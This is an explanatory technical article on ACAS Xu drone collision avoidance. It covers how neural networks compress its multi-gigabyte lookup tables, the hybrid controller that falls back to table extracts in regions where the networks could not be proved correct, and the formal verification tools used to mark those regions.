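# Hybrid ACAS Xu collision avoidance: neural networks backed by lookup tables or rules

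## ACAS Xu, its tables and the networks that compress them

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has developed with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre using tables that its designers computed in advance. Those tables fill several gigabytes, more than current avionics computers can hold. Small neural networks can replace them at about a thousandth of the size, but in some encounters a network gives a different instruction from the table. A hybrid controller uses the network where engineers have shown that it agrees with the table, and uses a stored piece of the table or a rule elsewhere.

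ACAS Xu had a successful flight test on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Its performance standard, ED-275 in Europe and DO-386 in the United States, dates from December 2020, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

### What the system does each second

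Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe a cycle that repeats once per second. Sensors deliver new measurements, and software uses them to estimate where the two aircraft are and how they are moving. The system then looks up that estimate in the table to get an instruction, called an advisory. The aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder, which may or may not have its own collision avoidance system.

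ACAS Xu has five horizontal advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means the ownship can keep its course. Weak left and weak right command a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right command a turn of 3 degrees per second. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* explains that the full system can also issue vertical advisories or a blend of both kinds. Work on compressing ACAS Xu has concentrated on the horizontal tables.

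Seven inputs describe an encounter. The table stores answers only for selected values of each input, and one combination of those values is a grid point. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values in each dimension:

| Input | Symbol | Values in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder (range) | ρ | 41 |
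| Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading (bearing) | θ | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | ψ | 39 |
| Ownship speed | v_own | 12 |
| Intruder speed | v_int | 12 |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | τ | 10 |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | 5 |

The first five inputs describe the encounter as seen from above. Only τ reflects altitude, and it is zero when the two aircraft are already at the same height. The previous advisory is included to keep the system consistent from one second to the next, so that it does not, for example, order a left turn straight after a right one without good reason. Measurements rarely fall exactly on the grid, so the system uses the nearest grid point.

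### Where the costs come from

TCAS, the older system, chooses advisories using a long list of hand-written rules that assume pilots respond predictably. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told them to climb, and their aircraft collided with another whose crew was following TCAS. TCAS later gained a rule for that case. Kochenderfer and colleagues wanted a method that accounts for variation in pilots' responses from the start.

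The method models collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the position and motion of both aircraft), a set of actions (the advisories), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a penalty for each step. The penalty is very large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert. Reversing or strengthening an advisory also carries a penalty. The future in such a model can depend only on the current state and action. This is another reason to include the previous advisory among the inputs, since the model could not penalize a reversal without it.

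The expected cost of advisory *a* in state *s* is then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the minimum runs over the advisories a′ available there. In words, it is the cost of acting now plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step.

The designers solve this equation by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time. At the moment of potential collision, the cost is known to be very high if the aircraft are in the same place and low otherwise. One step earlier, each advisory leads to several possible next states with different likelihoods. In a vertical example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, a climb command usually moves the aircraft up one grid cell, but sometimes two or none. The cost of climbing is the cost of the alert plus the average cost of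 those cells, weighted by likelihood. The calculation repeats for every action and state in that time step, then moves back another step, until every state has a cost for every action.

Those costs are the lookup table. In flight the system reads the five costs for the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest one. (Some papers, including the one by Julian and colleagues, store scores and pick the highest. Only the sign changes.)

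The tables store a cost for each of the five advisories, not just the best one, because ACAS Xu needs all five costs to account for sensor noise and multiple intruders. Since sensors are noisy, it works with a weighted set of possible states, adds up each advisory's weighted costs across the set and picks the advisory with the lowest total. With several intruders, it can combine the costs from each encounter in a similar way.

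### Why the tables do not fit

The grid has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12, or 89,799,840, states for each of the five previous advisories. Boniol and colleagues put each table at 944 MB, or about two bytes per cost, so the format wastes little space. The full set takes up roughly 4.7 GB.

The raw output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues report that removing states where neighbouring values varied smoothly reduced the table they worked with in 2018 by a factor of 180. The reduced table still had 120 million states and 600 million numbers, and needed over 2 GB.

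According to Christensen and colleagues, the latest variants of a GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB of working memory. That is too little to hold even one of the five tables. Small drones may have less memory. Boniol and colleagues tried four embedded computer boards and could not load the original tables on any of them.

A desktop computer handles such a table easily, but adding memory to an aircraft means certifying new hardware, which is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted something that would run on existing equipment. They found no formal limit on storage and assumed that 120 MB would be small enough.

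### The 45 networks

Ordinary file compression does not solve the problem, because the system may need any part of the table at any moment and would have to unpack the whole table into memory. Julian and colleagues therefore looked for a function that approximates the table. A linear fit was useless because its typical error was about as large as the spread of the values. Decision trees, which split the data repeatedly by comparing one input with a threshold, did better, but trees of up to 100 MB still gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states.

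A neural network did much better. It passes the seven inputs through layers of simple units called neurons and returns five scores. Each neuron computes a sum of its inputs using adjustable weights, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Only the weights need to be stored. The first version had around 600,000 of them, took up 2.4 MB and gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of grid points.

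Networks are usually trained to minimise mean squared error, which measures how accurate the values are but not whether they are in the right order. In many states the best two advisories have almost the same score, so a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues added a heavier penalty for errors that make the best advisory appear worse or any other appear better. With this asymmetric penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% with plain squared error.

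But one evaluation of the network took fifty times as long as a table lookup, and the system may need hundreds of evaluations within its one-second cycle when there are up to 30 intruders. To reduce the runtime, the team trained a separate small network for each combination of previous advisory and τ interval. With five advisories and nine intervals, this makes 45 networks (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). Each network takes the other five inputs, and only one has to run for a given state. The runtime dropped to slightly below that of the table.

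In the 2018 paper, these networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Later research has used a set with slightly wider layers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, or 50 per layer. Each of these wider networks has 13,305 weights and offsets, which take up about 53 kB at four bytes each, or 2.4 MB for all 45 networks. Nine networks, just under 0.5 MB in total, replace one table of 944 MB. The set has also become a standard test for verification software, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses it.

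Splitting the network made the system less safe at first. In 10 million simulated encounters, the aircraft came dangerously close with a probability of 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ using the table and 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter higher, using the first set of small networks. This was partly because of a penalty in the table that keeps the system from declaring an encounter over too early. The penalty applies in a sharply bounded region, so the cost of COC jumps at the edge, and a network represents a jump badly because it is a continuous function. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by formula afterwards. They also trained the networks to match the advisories the system gives after adjusting the costs in flight. The final set of networks lowered the probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, marginally better than the table, but reversed its advisories somewhat more often (3.1%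 against 2.7%).

### What an average agreement rate hides

The networks take up a thousandth of the space the tables need and perform about as well in simulation. But simulation covers only a sample of encounters, and Julian and colleagues write that it cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The agreement rate, meaning the share of inputs on which network and table give the same advisory, has a different weakness. Much of the table consists of encounters that require no action, and these can account for most of a network's agreement with it.

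Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, the first for each previous advisory, with the table point by point. They did this separately for states where the table's advisory is COC and states where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement on COC states | Agreement on states that need a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
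| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

If, for illustration, 95% of grid points were COC, Network 1 would have an overall agreement rate of 95.7%. That is only 0.7 percentage points higher than the score of a program that always returned COC and so never advised a maneuver.

The pattern may arise because COC states form large uniform regions, which are easy to approximate, while the turning advisories occupy narrower regions with complicated borders. Near those borders, a small change in the encounter can require a different turn.

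Some of the gap may exist because the networks were not trained on the tables they are compared with. Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks as an early prototype, and the table behind the 2018 work had 120 million states, while the five tables of 2026 have about 450 million in total. Julian and colleagues measured 90–94% for turning advisories on their own table, which also suggests a mismatch, although that figure is for the single large network. New networks trained on the current tables might well do better than 57–70%.

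Not every mismatch is dangerous. The comparison counts a weak left in place of a strong left as a failure, just as it does COC. In one simulated encounter from 2018, the network turned the opposite way from the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that occurred with the table. But an agreement rate doesn't distinguish harmless mismatches from dangerous ones, and a manufacturer who has to show that a compressed system behaves like the standardised one cannot leave a third of the turning advisories unexplained.

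One solution is to compress the table exactly, as Boniol and colleagues do with binary decision diagrams. The other is to keep the networks and add a fallback. Engineers have the complete table on the ground, so before any flight they can find where a network departs from it and store the correct answers for those places on board alongside the network. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed such a controller for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*.

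## How the hybrid controller chooses between network and table

The design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* came out of a working group on certification. The paper's ten authors worked at Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the French defence procurement agency DGA, the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the engineering firms Scalian and Apsys. The group started in April 2019 and brought together AI researchers and certification experts from aviation, the car industry, railways and energy to study how a manufacturer could certify a system that contains a trained network. ACAS Xu was a good place to start because the network replaces a table that already holds the right answers, which Pagetti (2022) calls the "simplest situation" in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*.

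### Train, mark, switch

Engineers first train the networks to imitate the table. Then, still on the ground, they divide the input space into boxes bounded by neighbouring grid values and use formal verification tools to mark every box where they cannot show that the network keeps to the table's advisories. On board, the check module checks whether the current encounter lies in a marked box. If it does, the advisory comes from the safety net, an extract of the original table that covers only the marked boxes. Otherwise, the network supplies the advisory.

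The paper describes the marked regions as places where the network differs from the table and may endanger the aircraft, but its test checks only whether the two differ. If the network advises a weak left in a box where the table has only strong left, that box goes to the safety net, just as it would for a wrong clear-of-conflict (COC) advisory. The safety net may therefore hold more of the table than safety alone requires, but no one has to decide which mismatches are harmless.

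This division between network and table depends on the network's weights staying fixed after training. A fixed network always returns the same costs for the same inputs, so engineers can find its errors in advance and expect them at the same inputs in flight. If the network kept learning in service, the marks showing where it errs would soon be out of date.

### One encounter, two routes

Suppose two drones approach each other head-on at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, the speeds for which the team built its safety net. The intruder is 30,000 feet away and the previous advisory is COC. Everything in this example except the speeds is illustrative.

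The check module has a list of marked boxes for this previous advisory. With both speeds fixed and τ at zero, only range, bearing and relative heading can vary, so six numbers describe each box: a lower and an upper bound for each of the three. The encounter is inside a box if

l_ρ ≤ ρ ≤ u_ρ, l_θ ≤ θ ≤ u_θ and l_ψ ≤ ψ ≤ u_ψ.

At 30,000 feet, no marked box satisfies all three conditions, so the check module passes the inputs to the network for COC. Of the five costs the network returns, the one for COC is the lowest, and the ownship keeps its course.

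The aircraft close at 852 feet per second, so after 25 seconds they are about 8,700 feet apart. The system has ordered a weak left turn, so the check module now searches the boxes for that previous advisory instead. This time it finds a match, close to the border between weak left and strong left. The safety net takes the nearest grid point in its extract, reads the five stored costs and returns the advisory with the lowest cost, strong left. The network might have returned strong left too, because a whole box is marked even if the network is wrong in only one corner of it. A second later the encounter has probably moved into another box, and the controller may use the network again.

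Christensen and colleagues also describe searching the stored boxes first and running the network only if none of them contains the input. The check module in the 2021 diagram is labeled "pre-defined safe box", which suggests that the controller stores the safe boxes rather than the marked ones. Either list would give the same result, since every box is either marked or not. But there are far fewer marked boxes, and the team counted those when it estimated memory.

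### Training a network to memorise

The 2021 team trained and evaluated its networks on the whole table, whereas developers normally hold out some data for testing. Held-out data helps detect overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The team welcomed overfitting because the table already contains every grid point on which the network should agree with it. The resulting agreement rates are exact counts over the table, so they have no sampling error.

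Real encounters fall between grid points, and a network can match the table at every corner of a box but behave differently inside it. This is one reason to verify whole boxes afterwards.

All the networks used ReLU neurons and were trained the same way. The team scaled inputs and outputs to between −1 and 1 and used Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, with batches of 8,912 states and an initial learning rate of 0.002.

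Two features of the table make it hard for a network to imitate. At ranges below 5,000 feet, each cost function switches quickly from 0 to 15,000. The cost of COC also has a local offset of 4,000 when the previous advisory was a turn. This offset looks like the penalty that Julian and colleagues removed before training. The 2021 team kept the offset and searched for a network shape that could fit it.

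A jump in the table's costs can cause a network to give wrong advisories. Suppose the cost of COC jumps from 1,000 to 5,000 at some boundary, while weak left costs 3,000 on both sides. The table switches from COC to weak left exactly at the boundary. A network is continuous, so it can only replace the jump with a steep ramp. The ramp crosses 3,000 near the boundary, and the network gives the wrong advisory between that crossing and the boundary. More neurons can make the ramp steeper and the region of error narrower, but the error disappears only if the ramp crosses 3,000 exactly at the boundary.

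### Which networks came closest

The team compared two training targets. In regression, the network learns the five costs, and the system then picks the advisory with the lowest cost. In classification, the network learns the best advisory directly. The team also varied the width of the hidden layers. In regular50, every hidden layer has 50 neurons. In decreasing128, the hidden layers narrow from 128 neurons to 64, 32 and 16, while decreasing256 starts at 256.

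These are the agreement rates with the table. The first row is the older network design from *Reluplex*.

| Network | Training target | All ranges | Below 20,000 ft | Below 500 ft | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Costs | 93.22% | 82.42% | 68.25% | 13,305 |
| regular50 | Costs | 95.42% | 87.44% | 71.52% | 15,855 |
| decreasing128 | Costs | 95.81% | 89.18% | 75.62% | 28,229 |
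| decreasing256 | Costs | 96.33% | 90.82% | 79.74% | 111,173 |
| decreasing256 | Advisory | 76.06% | 76.08% | 86.43% | 111,173 |

The parameter counts don't quite fit the published shapes. Each of the three new designs has as many parameters as it would with one more hidden layer, as wide as its widest, so decreasing128 probably had two layers of 128 neurons. If all three do have the extra layer, regular50 is the older design with a seventh hidden layer.

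For every network trained on costs, agreement with the table falls as the aircraft get closer. The mix of advisories explains much of this. COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories when the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, but only 15% when they are within 5,000 feet, where strong left accounts for 38% and strong right for 36%. The regular50 network was trained on the same table it was tested on, yet it still gave a different advisory in 28% of states below 500 feet. Outdated training data may therefore contribute to the gap that Boniol and colleagues measured, but it can't fully explain it.

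At very short range the five costs are also nearly equal, which makes their order hard to learn. If costs ran from 0 to 15,000, for example, a difference of 15 between two advisories would shrink to 0.002 after scaling. The team treats short range as the most critical case, but a near mid-air collision is usually defined as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For two aircraft at the same altitude, avoidance has already failed below 500 feet, and the costs may be so close because no turn helps much any more. The column for ranges below 20,000 feet is probably more informative about useful advisories than the figures below 500 feet, although it also includes many easy COC states.

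The team concluded that regression works better than classification and suggested that this is because the advisory regions have square borders, which shallow networks represent badly. Regression leads by 20 percentage points overall, but the classification network leads by almost seven below 500 feet. This makes sense if near-equal costs are the difficulty there, because a classifier doesn't have to reproduce them. The team tried only one classification network, using the same recipe as for the regression networks, so the comparison is weak evidence against classification in general. A stronger reason to prefer regression is that ACAS Xu needs all five costs, which a network trained only to pick the best advisory doesn't supply.

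It is also unclear whether the decreasing networks beat regular50 because of their shape or their size. The team supposed that wide early layers help to represent the offsets, but decreasing128 has almost twice as many parameters as regular50, and decreasing256 has seven times as many. The team did not compare them with a regular network of the same size, so the extra parameters could account for the whole gain.

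The team continued with regular50 and decreasing128. Using decreasing256 instead of decreasing128 would have raised overall agreement by half a percentage point but roughly quadrupled the number of parameters.

These rates affect a hybrid controller's size more than its correctness. Christensen and colleagues point out that even a very poor network can be made safe with a large enough table. A better network needs a smaller table, and modest gains in agreement can make it much smaller. The older design and decreasing128 differ by less than three percentage points in overall agreement, but with fixed speeds the older design left 24,057 of 304,000 boxes to the safety net, while decreasing128 left only 1,664.

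### Run-time assurance

Pairing a complex component with a trusted one is an established idea in control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system as long as a monitor finds it within safe limits. When the system gets too close to those limits, a conventional controller takes over.

Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM published a practice for it in 2017, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, and a broader edition in 2021, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standard covers any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, which could be a trained network or a commercial part with no development records. Design assurance normally shows that developers specified,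 built and tested a component with enough rigour. Run-time assurance limits what the component can do to the aircraft, and the standard allows it as an alternative or a supplement to design assurance.

The 2021 edition puts four trusted parts around the complex function:

- an input manager, which validates incoming data and checks it for consistency
- a safety monitor, which watches the complex function, the aircraft or both
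- a switch, which passes on one output
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft in a safe state

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the 2017 edition to learned components. According to the paper, such a component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

The 2021 team also cites the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University. Airbus, Thales and Collins Aerospace took part in its project on machine learning, alongside Boeing, NASA, the FAA and others. The team presents a fallback for learned components as a strong recommendation of AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020). AVSI's own wording is more conditional. It concludes that Simplex-style monitoring could keep a system safe enough, provided that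 the monitor can detect and intercept bad behaviour in time. It also sets conditions for anyone who takes this route:

- The monitor and backup need suitable separation from the learned component, so that a failure in one cannot spread to the others.
- Trusted parts must control the switch.
- The protective architecture needs the same engineering rigour as other safety-critical avionics.
- If the backup does less than the main system, developers must show that it is still sufficient in every situation they anticipate.

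The hybrid controller fits this pattern closely. The networks are the complex function, the check module does the monitoring and switching, and the safety net is the recovery function. The check module and safety net have no learned components, so their developers can follow DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software.

ASTM's safety monitor tracks behaviour during the flight and intervenes when a value crosses a threshold, which must leave enough time for recovery. The check module instead examines only the inputs and chooses between the network and the table before the network runs. It doesn't need a bad advisory to appear first, which mostly removes AVSI's concern about detecting one in time.

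The drawback is that the check module does not examine the network's output. If a memory fault altered one of the weights in flight, the network could give wrong advisories in unmarked boxes and the check module would keep selecting it. An ASTM-style monitor might catch such a fault, but the hybrid design has to rely on the hardware or on separate integrity checks. Bad sensor data is a similar problem, because a wrong range measurement affects the check module, the network and the safety net alike. ASTM's architecture uses an input manager to screen such data. The 2021 design has no equivalent inside the controller and depends on the parts of ACAS Xu that estimate the aircraft's positions beforehand.

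### When the fallback is also the specification

The backup lookup table is a better controller than the neural networks, which are used only because they are smaller. This reverses most run-time assurance designs, where the complex function is used because it performs better and the backup is a simpler system that keeps the aircraft safe with some loss of performance.

This removes two of the hardest problems in run-time assurance. One is deciding what counts as misbehaviour. AVSI discusses a network that classifies images and doubts that any monitor could reliably detect a misclassification in flight. A monitor could still check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from every object, but that would not show whether the classification was right. For ACAS Xu, the standard includes the table, and the 2021 team takes the table as its requirement, so any departure from it is an error by definition.

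The other problem is showing that the backup is good enough, because a simplified backup needs its own safety argument for every situation in which it might take over. The safety net returns the same advisories as the full table, so switching to it from the network doesn't reduce performance. The controller can also switch as often as necessary, whereas many backups are a last resort.

Few other learned components have such a reference. For example, no table lists the right answer for every image a camera might take, and AVSI notes that it is hard even to define what it means to recognise a pedestrian. The approach best suits other systems that already run on large tables, which the 2021 team names as its next application.

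Using one table for training, checking and fallback also has a drawback. An error in the table would reach both the network, through its training data, and the safety net, through its extract of the table, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Boniol and colleagues object, more practically, that keeping pieces of the table uses some of the memory saved and makes the system more complicated. How much this matters depends on how many boxes are marked.

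The controller's safety depends mostly on the marks, because the check module has no other information about where the network is reliable. If engineers mistakenly left a box unmarked, the controller would use the network's advisory there in flight without comparing it with the table.

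## Proving region by region where the network may be trusted

Each box contains infinitely many possible encounters, so testing the network on samples can reveal an error but can never rule one out. The 2021 team therefore decided which boxes to mark using formal verification, which analyzes the network's weights to reach a conclusion about every point in a box.

### Boxes and Property 1

A box is a product of intervals, one for each of the p inputs that can vary:

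l = [low₁, high₁] × [low₂, high₂] × … × [low_p, high_p]

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, the ends of each interval are neighbouring grid values, so a box has a grid point at every corner and none inside. The box has 8 corners if only range, bearing and relative heading vary, and 32 if the two speeds vary as well.

Let decisions_NN(l) be the set of advisories that the network returns somewhere in box l, and decisions_LUT(l) the same set for the table. The team trusts the network on l if

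decisions_NN(l) ⊆ decisions_LUT(l)

This condition is Property 1. The table's possible advisories within a box are easy to compute. ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, so they are the advisories at the box's corners. The network's possible advisories are harder to compute because its advisory can change anywhere in the box.

If all corners of a box have the same advisory, the network must return that advisory throughout the box. This applied to 87% of boxes in the 2021 experiment. The other 13%, about 39,500 boxes, lie across a border between advisories. The requirement there is looser, and the network may return any corner's advisory at any point.

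Earlier verification of ACAS Xu networks covered much less than Property 1, which applies to every box, and the boxes together fill the whole grid. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, the first of which is also called Property 1 but is unrelated. As restated in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), it requires the score for COC to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the ownship. A network could satisfy that requirement and still advise a turn in the wrong direction at close range.

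### Three boxes with made-up costs

Suppose there are only two advisories, COC and weak left, and a verification tool has computed a range for each of the network's costs in each of three boxes. The system chooses the advisory with the lower cost.

| Box | Table's advisory at every corner | Network's cost of COC | Network's cost of weak left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | COC | 200 to 600 | 900 to 1,400 | Proved |
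| B | Weak left | 700 to 1,100 | 600 to 800 | Undecided |
| C | Weak left | 300 to 500 | 800 to 1,200 | Refuted |

In box A, the highest possible cost of COC is 600 and the lowest possible cost of weak left is 900. The network therefore returns COC everywhere in the box. The table does too, so the controller can use the network there.

In box C the ranges also do not overlap, but they are in the wrong order. The network returns COC throughout the box, although the table specifies a turn, so the safety net handles this box.

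In box B the ranges overlap between 700 and 800, so they alone can't show whether the network is correct throughout the box. It might give COC a cost of 720 and weak left a cost of 780 at the same point, which would be an error. But the two costs may also rise and fall together, so that weak left has the lower cost at every point.

The ranges are over-approximations, so they include every cost the network can produce and possibly some it never does. If no combination of costs in these ranges leads to a forbidden advisory, the network can't return one. If some combination does, that doesn't show the network is wrong, because it may never produce those costs.

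### How DeepPoly computes bounds

The team first ran every box through DeepPoly, a tool based on abstract interpretation. Methods in this family pass a whole set of inputs through the network instead of a single point.

The simplest such method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and upper bound for each neuron from the bounds in the previous layer. It loses track of how values depend on each other. Lemesle and colleagues give the example of a number x between −1 and 1. The difference x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2. This kind of error builds up quickly in a network because every neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer.

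DeepPoly tracks how neurons depend on one another by storing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons. To bound the difference between two costs, it substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. This lets terms common to both costs cancel before it applies the box's limits on the inputs.

For L layers of N neurons, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* gives operation counts on the order of LN² for interval arithmetic and L²N³ for DeepPoly. With six layers of 50 neurons, DeepPoly needs roughly 300 times as many operations, but it is still fast on networks this small.

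The weighted sums in a network are linear, so DeepPoly handles them exactly. Only the ReLU step forces it to approximate. There are three cases for a neuron whose input x ranges from low to high within the box:

- If low is at least zero, the neuron's output h equals x, and the bound is exact.
- If high is at most zero, h is zero, and the bound is again exact.
- If the range includes both signs, the graph of h has a kink, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines.

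The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which gives h ≤ high · (x − low) / (high − low). The lower line gives either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Every point between the lines counts as possible, although the neuron only produces values on the kinked graph.

DeepPoly is more precise on small boxes because most neurons there receive inputs of only one sign, and it handles those neurons exactly. If no neuron's input changes sign, the network is linear on that box.

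### Why close costs defeat DeepPoly

A network with a single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 in a box where the table has COC at every corner. The neuron outputs h = max(0, x), and the two costs are

cost of COC = x/2

cost of weak left = h + c

where c is a fixed number. The network is right if weak left always costs more, so the gap g = h + c − x/2 must stay above zero. For negative x the gap is c − x/2 and for positive x it is c + x/2. Either way it is smallest at x = 0, where it equals c. The network is therefore correct throughout the box exactly when c is positive.

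DeepPoly doesn't find that minimum. With the lower line h ≥ 0, it gets g ≥ c − x/2, which is lowest at x = 1. The resulting bound is c − 0.5, half a unit too low. (The other lower line gives the same bound.)

| c | True minimum of the gap | DeepPoly's bound | DeepPoly's result | Network correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Proved | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Unknown | Yes |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | Unknown | No |

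DeepPoly's bounds are equally loose in all three rows. This doesn't matter when the costs are far apart, but when they are close it prevents a proof, and DeepPoly can't distinguish a network that is narrowly right from one that is narrowly wrong.

A real network has hundreds of neurons, and each one that changes sign within the box can loosen the bounds further. Suppose the network's outputs run from −1 to 1 and represent costs from 0 to 15,000. If the bounds are off by 0.01, DeepPoly can only prove boxes where the right advisory's cost is more than 75 lower than any other's.

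The 2021 team plotted which tool had settled each box and found that DeepPoly quickly proved boxes where the costs differed widely but failed to prove those where the costs were close. The difficult boxes lay where ACAS Xu issues a turn advisory. When the intruder is far away, COC clearly has the lowest cost, but when it is near, a weak and a strong turn in the same direction may have almost the same cost. The steep change in costs below 5,000 feet probably makes proofs harder still, because the network's outputs must change quickly within a single box to fit it, and more of its neurons then change sign.

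Engineers could still build a safe controller with DeepPoly alone by having the safety net cover every box DeepPoly left undecided. But the network would then mostly handle encounters that require no turn, and the safety net would have to store many of the turns that the network gets right.

### What Reluplex and Planet settle

The team passed the undecided boxes to Reluplex and Planet, two exact solvers. The engineers ask such a solver for a counterexample, meaning a point x in the box and an advisory a such that

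- a is not in decisions_LUT(l), and
- the network's cost for a at x is no higher than its cost for any other advisory.

If no such point exists, Property 1 holds. If the solver finds one, the box fails.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU isn't linear, so Reluplex represents it by two variables, the neuron's input and its output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the input. It then looks for values that satisfy all the other constraints and corrects the pairs that violate the ReLU.

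In the one-neuron example with c = 0.2, Reluplex would look for a point where the gap is zero or less. It might start with x = 1 and h = 0, which gives a gap of −0.3. But the neuron outputs 1 at x = 1, so h must be 1, which raises the gap to 0.7. If repairs like this keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem in two. For x ≥ 0, h equals x and the gap is 0.2 + x/2. For x ≤ 0, h is zero and the gap is 0.2 − x/2. The gap is at least 0.2 in both cases, so there is no counterexample, and Reluplex has proved the box that DeepPoly couldn't. With c = −0.1, it would find a counterexample at x = 0, and the box would fail.

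Splitting makes exact solvers slow. Each neuron's input can be positive or negative, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex avoids most of the work by splitting only when repairs fail, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the neurons.

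According to *PEREGRiNN* (2020), Planet combines a convex relaxation with a SAT solver. It starts with the relaxation, which simplifies the problem by replacing each neuron's kinked graph with a simpler region around it. The SAT solver searches through combinations of yes-or-no choices, in this case whether each neuron's input is positive or negative.

Christensen and colleagues point out that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, which limits it to small regions. The box method works well within that limit because the solver checks only one small region at a time, but the number of regions is a difficulty.

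### Errors in the verification itself

An exact solver always reaches an answer eventually, but a hard box can take days. Engineers can set a time limit without endangering the aircraft, because the safety net covers any unproved box. Stopping too early only makes the safety net larger. A false proof is much worse, because it leaves a faulty box without the safety net.

The annual competition for such tools scores them with the same imbalance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct result earns 10 points, an unknown result earns none and a wrong result loses 150.

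Rounding can produce a false proof. The mathematics of DeepPoly and Reluplex assumes real numbers, but computers round after each operation, and Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Lemesle and colleagues' tool PyRAT has a mode that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its proofs hold for real arithmetic, but that mode runs only on ordinary processors, not on faster graphics processors. Even with such a proof, the network on board the aircraft might return a slightly different cost from the one in the proof, because it rounds too.

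This matters only when two costs are nearly equal. Ladner and colleagues treat a counterexample separately if it violates the requirement only to within 10⁻⁴ on the network's outputs, a difference of less than one unit of cost on the scale used above. But near-ties are common at short range, so engineers can't ignore the problem. They could require the permitted advisory to win by a small margin and mark the boxes where it doesn't, which would make the safety net slightly larger.

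### The experiment with 304,000 boxes

The team fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second, the intruder's at 414 and τ at zero, assuming these speeds are usually the worst case. This gives 304,000 three-dimensional boxes.

The total of 304,000 boxes equals 5 × 40 × 40 × 38, so it probably covers all five previous advisories, with 60,800 boxes each. The grid that Boniol and colleagues describe would give 5 × 40 × 38 × 38, or 288,800, so the two groups may have used slightly different versions of the table.

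| Network | DeepPoly time | Reluplex and Planet time | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 14 min | 63 h | 24,057 | 7.9% |
| regular50 | 15 min | 48 h | about 6,900 | 2.3% |
| decreasing128 | 16 min | 56 h | 1,664 | 0.5% |

(The figure for regular50 is worked back from the size of its safety net, which Christensen and colleagues give as 162 kB, at 24 bytes per box. The same calculation gives exactly 1,664 boxes for decreasing128.)

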